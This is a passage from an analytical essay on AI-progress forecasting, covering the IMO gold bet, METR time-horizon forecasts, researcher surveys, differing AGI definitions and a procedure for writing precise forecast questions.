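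Before the 2025 contest, a comment on the bet's prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, proposed simplifying the criterion to a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold. Both models failed on problem 6, the designated hardest problem. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

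### How much the result bears on continuity

Christiano had written down in advance how he would respond. A gold medal might move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50. By Bayes' rule, the second change treats gold as

$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.3/0.7} \approx 2.3$$

times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't. He planned a smaller change if an AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, and that is what happened.

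Even a smaller change may be too much, for reasons Christiano gave. Automated theorem proving had attracted little investment, so the bet didn't test his claim about crowded fields. The field also had little economic importance and no good trend to extrapolate. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The odds also reflected how fast people expected progress to be more directly than how smooth they expected it to be. Someone who expected rapid, steady progress could have given gold a 50 per cent chance. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent, and Christiano worried that his own position might be the unusual one.

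A gold medal is also a threshold score. The best announced result rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 systems were specialised and had extra time, while the 2025 models worked within the contest's limits. If anything, the evidence slightly favours gradual progress, because neither 2025 model solved all six problems. Christiano had guessed that a gold-winning AI would have only about a 20 per cent chance of doing so, and suspected that Yudkowsky thought it more likely to jump straight past human level.

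Yudkowsky made the better forecast of when AI would win gold and deserves the credit he was promised, but the bet is much weaker evidence about whether AI progress is discontinuous.

### Greenblatt's missing jump of 2025

A clearer test came from a forecast with a fixed task suite, success rate and date. Early in 2025 Greenblatt thought models might reach a 50 per cent time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by about August. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress on checkable programming tasks. But GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been faster than in earlier years, though a single bump when OpenAI released o3 could explain the speedup.

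He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45. He also expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 8-hour mark in February 2026, about half a year later than he had once thought plausible. The model was still ahead of his revised forecast. If the time horizon had doubled every 170 days from METR's updated estimate of about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, it would have reached 12 hours in June.

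By November the longest horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. At Greenblatt's rate, horizons would reach that length in December 2026 starting from the updated GPT-5 estimate, or in April 2027 starting from the original. His forecast was therefore either about right or several months too slow, depending on which estimate is used.

METR's latest doubling time, however, is about 110 days, much shorter than the 170 days. It is closer to the 96-day doubling time that Greenblatt said would bring month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, an outcome he gave roughly a one-in-four chance. But at 110 days per doubling, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's updated figure to nearly 70 hours by November. Either the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones would, or the faster growth began well after GPT-5.

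Greenblatt was right that 2025 had no very large jump on METR's tasks. He also expected the next year or two to feel relatively steady, which looks less accurate given the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's, so whether 2026 had the kind of jump he was looking for depends on which trend is used for comparison.

### The disagreement about self-improvement

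Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone used the same measure. Christiano and colleagues discussed how long an AI would need to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level without human help ("foom"). They agreed that an AI able to do this in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano expected years to pass between the two, guessing that the time required would halve each year. At that rate, getting from two years to two hours would take about 13 years, so the slower AI would finish long before anyone could build the faster one.

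Yudkowsky doubted that the curve would be so smooth. GPT-3 couldn't have improved itself in this way however long it ran, so the time required starts at infinity. Cotra suggested that the two men disagreed mainly about the first finite time, which Christiano expected to be long and Yudkowsky expected to be fairly short. That disagreement is about how intelligence works and has little to do with the choice of task category.

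In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also described an earlier stage, when AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. METR's estimate for Anthropic resembles the start of this stage, but it covers one company and mostly checkable tasks, and the speed-up across all developers was only 1.4 times.

Research at double speed fits Christiano's prediction better than a world where AI contributes nothing until the end. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, since he allowed for a strange period of perhaps three months or two years with half-brilliant systems in use. They disagree more sharply about what happens next. Christiano expects each doubling of AI's abilities to take somewhat less time than the last, starting from about a year, while Yudkowsky thinks progress could go from slow to explosive as soon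 as an AI crosses the threshold.

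## Writing forecast questions whose answers do not depend on a vague category

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their Olympiad bet because it specified a contest, a score and a range of years. Many forecasts use only a broad category, such as "all tasks" or "AGI", and a small change in the wording of the category can move the predicted date by decades.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

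The clearest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the round from autumn 2023, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. In that round, 1,714 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

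The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose 352 respondents put that milestone 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

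The two dates also seem to be in the wrong order. Suppose an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines can take it over once they can do the slowest of them to automate. If $T_i$ is the date for task $i$, then

$$\max_{\text{occupations}}\left(\max_{i\,\in\,\text{occupation}} T_i\right) \le \max_{\text{all tasks}} T_i$$

so the last occupation can't come after the last task. Grace and colleagues make a similar point, though they allow that people may understand the relation between tasks and occupations differently.

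They don't know what causes the gap but offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or think of adoption despite the instruction not to. The question about all occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

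That last explanation looks strong, because a date for "every" member of a category depends on the slowest one, and these respondents had just been asked to imagine which one that would be. Physical work looks like a weaker explanation, since the occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Giving half the respondents the same warm-up before the question about tasks would test this.

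Oddly, respondents also expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years later than their forecast for machines doing every task. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a newer round, from December 2024, in which the median date for such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow.

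Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a stated year. The first group's answers implied an even chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied an even chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two sets of answers equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

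A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would be able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Asking about 90 per cent of tasks rather than every task prevents a single task that is hard to automate from determining the date. But respondents still had to guess which tasks were included, and whether a task that employs millions counted the same as one that employs a dozen.

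### Cotra's 24 hours

A forecast about one published number avoids most of these problems. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast that METR's longest reported time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. That was her median; her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up.

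After an uncertain estimate in February put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once. She now guessed that the time horizon in December would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast and almost two doublings below her March guess. In January she predicted the number METR would report, while in March she predicted what agents could really do on tasks like METR's. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it settles the January forecast much better than the March one.

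Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, two in each of five categories. She gave the easier task in each pair an 80 per cent chance and the harder one 20 per cent. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, scored the forecasts in August. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and organising events.

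Several of the ten forecasts were hard to score even with the evidence available. One was that agents could write a publishable mathematics paper "from scratch". Agents had proved more than a dozen open results, but some readers doubted that they could explain their work well enough. Another was that AI could organise a child's birthday party. Cotra consulted two AI models and got different answers, one that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it and the other that it probably hadn't happened. She hadn't specified whether the forecast required a public example.

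### The 85 per cent milestone in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might reach superhuman ability. The mid-2025 section describes coding agents that make substantial changes on their own, and a footnote gives a forecast that they would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. In the comments on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's co-authors explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

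The best score by then was 74.5 per cent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's authors, gives the starting score as 72 per cent, so models made only 2.5 of the 13 points of progress that the forecast required. Models that could try each bug several times had already passed 80 per cent that summer, and the footnote didn't specify how many tries were allowed.

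By the end of 2025 the best score was 81 per cent. Anyone who judged the scenario by this milestone would have thought it far too fast, but the overall result depended on how the authors grouped their predictions. When they averaged across categories, progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The average across the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent and the median 84, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged 53 per cent. The authors preferred the lower figure because they didn't want computing power to count for nearly half of the result.

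Other measures later caught up with the scenario or moved ahead of it. The scenario had the largest AI company earning \$38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around \$65 billion. Todd puts the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was far behind the scenario in the early-2026 grading, but in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead. Some of that change may be due to different evidence, since the earlier grade relied on other estimates of how much AI helped.

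Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed" and reports that a major upgrade to the test set-up in February 2026 raised scores significantly. A score of 85 per cent after the upgrade would therefore not be comparable with the score that was forecast.

The scenario's forecasters also say that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they should have expected events to happen later than in the scenario more often than not. A reader who mistakes the most likely year for the median will count an ordinary delay as a failed forecast.

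### Forecasts of AGI that are about different events

Recent forecasts for AGI seem to agree on the next few years, but they describe different systems.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI": an agent can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | More likely than not before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
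| Lifland and colleagues | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human ones and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Legg's definition comes from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Digg reported in November 2026 that he had provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance of it before 2028. That matches the top of the range in the last row, but the last row's test, beating top experts at virtually everything, is far harder than doing what most people can do. Someone who gives both events the same probability expects much faster progress than Legg does.

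Hassabis's date is also less similar to Legg's than it looks. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. That resembles what Legg calls full AGI, which includes developing new scientific theories and which he expected three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's window ends in October 2029, so he is the more optimistic of the two about the more comparable event, unless Legg has since shortened that interval.

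Definitions of automated AI research can differ even when they sound alike. Let $A$ be the rate of progress with AI alone, $H$ the rate with a company's researchers and no AI, $H^*$ the rate with the world's best researchers and no AI, and $B$ the rate with the company's researchers and AI together.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cotra's "parity", August 2026 | $A > H$ |
| Lifland and colleagues' Superhuman AI Researcher | $A > H^*$ |
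| Cotra's near-full automation, January 2026 | $A > 0.75\,B$ |

Suppose $H$ is 1 and $H^*$ is 1.5. If $A$ is 1.6 and $B$ is 2.4, the first two conditions hold and the third fails, because people still add a lot. If $A$ is 1.4 and $B$ is 1.6, the first and third hold and the second fails. Cotra expects her two milestones to come at about the same time, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

A shared definition makes it clear when forecasters disagree about the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues' own methods also give different dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028.

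These definitions are precise but hard to check, since no company will dismiss its researchers to test how it does without them. Forecasters have to use stand-ins, which may be only weakly linked to the real milestone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what time horizon would correspond to an AI that a company valued more than its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other stand-ins, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

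### A procedure for writing the question

Most of these problems are avoidable if the writer settles six things before any results arrive.

1. **Fix the tasks, the scoring and the test conditions.** The conditions include the version of the benchmark, the number of attempts, the software around the model and the budget. The scoring rule can change the answer by a factor of two. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers of the software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, although the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

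2. **Ask about several categories separately.** Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue, so either category alone would have given the wrong impression of her judgement. Bundling categories into one question is worse. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, gives a 23 per cent chance to a scenario with prize-worthy novels, research that takes days instead of years, unbeatable programming and new cures for cancer. Four independent events with a 70 per cent chance each would all happen only 24 per cent of the time. A low figure for the bundle therefore says little about any one of them, and the question needs a rule for what happens if three come true.

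3. **State the baseline trend and how large a departure counts as a jump.** Todd explains that many of his forecasts from early 2025 fell halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it. Readers can't tell whether such a forecaster expects a jump unless they know which trend he started from. The starting value needs a source too. Cotra's 2025 revenue question used a baseline of \$4.5 billion, but a friend's figure was \$6.4 billion, which would cut the growth that followed from nearly sevenfold to less than fivefold.

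4. **Say what happens if the benchmark saturates or changes.** In August 2025 Todd forecast 32 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 per cent by September. A question about a jump on that benchmark in 2027 would be almost useless. A revised version should count only if someone retests the older models on it.

5. **Record the level and the slope separately**, so that a single large gain doesn't pass for a lasting speed-up.

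6. **Name who decides, and what happens if nobody runs the test.** If an untested ability counts as "no", the forecast partly measures whether someone will pay for the test. Cancelling the question avoids that.

Cotra notes that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Even questions that follow the procedure perfectly could overstate progress if a computer can mark all of them, so at least one should need human judges.

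### Rewriting one vague question

In the question "Will AI research ability make a step change in 2027?", "research ability" could mean designing experiments or carrying out a whole project, and "step change" could mean a sudden jump or faster improvement.

METR's time horizon, the obvious measure for a replacement, fails the fourth step. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 270 in a year without any acceleration, and tasks that long are hard to make and time. The compute multiplier from *TasteVal*, the test of experimental design described earlier, has a similar problem. If it kept doubling every three months from 2.3, it would be near 60 after 14 months. A model would then have to match what an expert achieves with 20 hours of GPU time using only 20 minutes, which may be too short for even one useful experiment.

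The final scores in *TasteVal* are a better choice because they double only every 14.6 months. The first two questions use these scores, with the same eight problems, computing limits and coding agent as the October 2026 study.

**Question 1, a jump in experimental design.** Will any model released in 2027 beat the previous record $S_{\text{old}}$ with a score $S_{\text{new}}$ such that

$$14.6\,\log_2\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}} - \text{months since the previous record} \ge 6\,?$$

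This is the AI Impacts formula, expressed in months. A model released three months after the last record that scored 1.6 times as high would be 6.9 months ahead, so the answer would be yes. At 1.5 times the score, it would be 5.5 months ahead, and the answer would be no. To guard against noise, the 95 per cent interval for the lead must also lie entirely above zero.

A simpler wording would ask whether any model in 2027 was six months above the old trend line, but the answer could be yes without a jump in scores. If scores doubled every 9.7 months from January onward, the best model would be six months above the line by December.

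**Question 2, a steeper slope in experimental design.** Will record scores in 2027 double every 9.7 months or faster, at least 1.5 times the old pace? The analyst fits a line to the year's records and allows it one upward step, so that a single jump isn't mistaken for a steeper slope. The answer is yes only if the 95 per cent interval for the new doubling time excludes the old one, 14.6 months. The question is cancelled if the year has fewer than five records.

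For both questions, if models reach the maximum on some problems, the analyst drops those problems and recalculates the old trend from the rest. If fewer than four problems remain, or nobody publishes results by the end of March 2028, the questions are cancelled.

**Question 3, whole research projects.** Will the best public model at the end of 2027 write acceptable papers on at least five of ten unpublished research questions, and will the best public model of December 2026 do so on at most one? Both models get six days and \$3,000 per project, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, plus the same GPU budget. Researchers who have worked on each question judge the papers without knowing which model wrote them. The questions must be new because a model might have seen the answers to old ones in training.

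If success on each paper were independent and equally likely, two equally able models would produce a result that lopsided at most about 2 per cent of the time. The earlier study had only two papers, too few to establish a trend for whole projects, so this question uses the older model as its baseline. A "yes" would mean that AI had become much better at whole projects within a year. To find out whether one release was responsible, the judges would also have to grade papers from the models released in between.
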